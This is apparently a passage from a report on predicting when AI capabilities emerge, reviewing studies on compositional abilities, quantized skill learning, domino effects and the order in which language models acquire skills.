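Some evidence suggests that internal measurements can do better. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined a population of models on question formation and bracket matching. Certain attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar data. Some patterns were good predictors even though experiments suggested that they hindered the behaviour they predicted. So a useful indicator need not be a component of the target capability, and finding one doesn't show whether capabilities share components.

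Howe's work does not yet resolve the problem these splits raise. Its false-alarm tests used models in which the data or the architecture made induction impossible. A harder test would check for false alarms in runs that could have acquired a capability but by chance did not. Without that test, we know the precursor can predict when a capability will arrive, but not whether it can predict which of several otherwise identical runs will acquire it.

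### Abilities that combine earlier ones

Some capabilities may arrive late because they are compositional, meaning that they combine several parts and have to wait for all of them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with a *diffusion model*, a kind of image generator that turns random noise into a picture. The pictures showed a circle or a triangle, large or small, red or blue. The model was trained on large red circles and on pictures that differ from them in one feature. The training data included no small blue triangles, which differ in all three features.

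The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but kept making things red until the tenth. At around the 20th pass, it could produce blue in new combinations that were one step away from the training pictures. It could produce the small blue triangle, which was two steps away, at around the 40th. Colour was what delayed it, because the model could already handle shape and size.

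Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring rule, because Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, size and colour, as in the conjunctive arithmetic at the start of this report. By the 20th pass, the model could draw small things, triangles and blue things in some new combinations, but it took until about the 40th to combine all three. An evaluator who tested each feature in easier combinations would have had warning of the combined ability, but would have expected it too soon.

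Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for how long a combination takes. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each part at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all *n* parts by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.05, a single part has a 50% chance of being in place by step 14, a full set of 10 parts by step 53, and a full set of 20 by step 66. Doubling the number of parts from 10 to 20 therefore adds only 13 steps. If this is roughly right, complicated capabilities may follow simple ones sooner than their complexity suggests.

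The formula also implies a limit on what an evaluator can learn from pass-or-fail tests of the parts. Suppose nine of the ten parts are in place. The last one takes another 20 steps on average, however long the evaluator has already waited, and the standard deviation is also close to 20 steps. The evaluator can use the battery to see that one part is missing and to estimate the odds that the capability will emerge in any given period, but not to predict precisely when it will emerge. A more precise prediction requires a measurement that changes while the model is still learning the part, as the previous-token score does for induction.

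Having all the sub-skills doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, either. In a less favourable training set, the label for one feature appeared only with small blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix the problem and sometimes erased what the model had already learned. Two models could therefore score equally well on separate tests of shape, size and colour but differ in whether they can combine them, depending on which combinations they saw in training.

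### Skills learned one at a time

The other explanation does not depend on skills sharing parts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate units, called quanta. A model has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Average error then falls smoothly as models grow, even though they acquire each skill suddenly, because the average combines many small jumps.

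Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of 500 puzzles to show that this can happen. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. The digits that matter for one puzzle don't help with another, and some puzzles appear far more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. The order was less regular when they varied the size of the network, perhaps because the random starting values influenced which puzzles each network learned. That would be a mild form of the splitting that Zhao and colleagues found.

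A battery can still help predict when a network will learn a skill, even if its tests don't measure components of that skill. The tenth most common puzzle appears about one twenty-fifth as often as the most common, and the hundredth about one six-hundredth as often. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, as Michaud and colleagues assume, an evaluator who sees which puzzles a network has learned can estimate when it will learn the next ones. But the evaluator must also know how often the target skill is useful in the training data, which scores on other skills don't reveal, and the estimate becomes inaccurate when developers change that data.

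The pattern is less clear in real language than in the puzzles. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, they found a few words that models suddenly became able to predict at a particular size. Predictions of most words improved at several sizes, which suggests that they draw on several skills. This brings the account somewhat closer to one based on shared components, because a forecaster would have to know which skills each prediction uses.

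Separate skills can also look as if they depend on each other. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network learned two unrelated tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times its frequency might suggest, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. The paper calls this the *domino effect*.

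Its explanation is that skills compete for a limited amount of change at each training step. If *p* is how common a skill is and *u* is how much of it remains to be learned, each skill's share of the change is approximately

*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (the sum of *pu* over all skills)

At the start, the common skill gets 91% of the change and the rare skill gets 9%. The rare skill's share rises to about 60% when the model has learned 95% of the common skill, and to about 86% when it has learned 99%. The rare skill then improves quickly because the model has finished learning the common skill, which had been taking most of the change, and not because it uses anything the model learned from that skill.

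A forecaster who saw this happen several times would probably conclude that the common skill was a precursor of the rare one. Forecasts based on that conclusion would be accurate as long as the training data stayed the same. But if a developer removed the common task from the data, the rare skill would emerge earlier, while the forecaster would expect it not to emerge at all.

*Physics of Skill Learning* also describes an experiment that distinguishes the two situations. A network learned to determine whether the number of ones was odd among digits 1 and 2, among digits 3 and 4, and among all four. It made progress on the four-digit task only after mastering both pairs, which fits either explanation. The researchers then replaced the four-digit task with one on digits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but for which the pairs are no use. The network took much longer to learn it, so learning the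 pairs had helped with the original task.

Evidence about the order in which language models learn skills mostly lacks this kind of control. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival explanations for such orders, including frequency, domino effects and prerequisites. Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, tracked 91 simple and composite tasks. Models learned copying first, then simple text changes and finding facts in a passage, with multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning near the end. They usually learned composite tasks no earlier than the parts.

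Models would show that order if they built composite skills from their parts, but also if they simply learned more common tasks first. Text that requires putting the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals is surely rarer than text that requires either operation alone, so a model that learned every task separately could also learn the composite last. The method also counts the order as correct when a composite and its part first appear in the same saved version, and each model had only about 20 saved versions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from ties, which would give an evaluator no lead time.

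An experiment on the training data could separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Skill-It, which treats one skill as depending on another if training on the second reduces the data needed to learn the first. To check a whole battery this way, researchers would have to retrain a model with and without the data for each sub-skill. That is practical for small models, but far too expensive for the leading models whose capabilities evaluators most want to predict.
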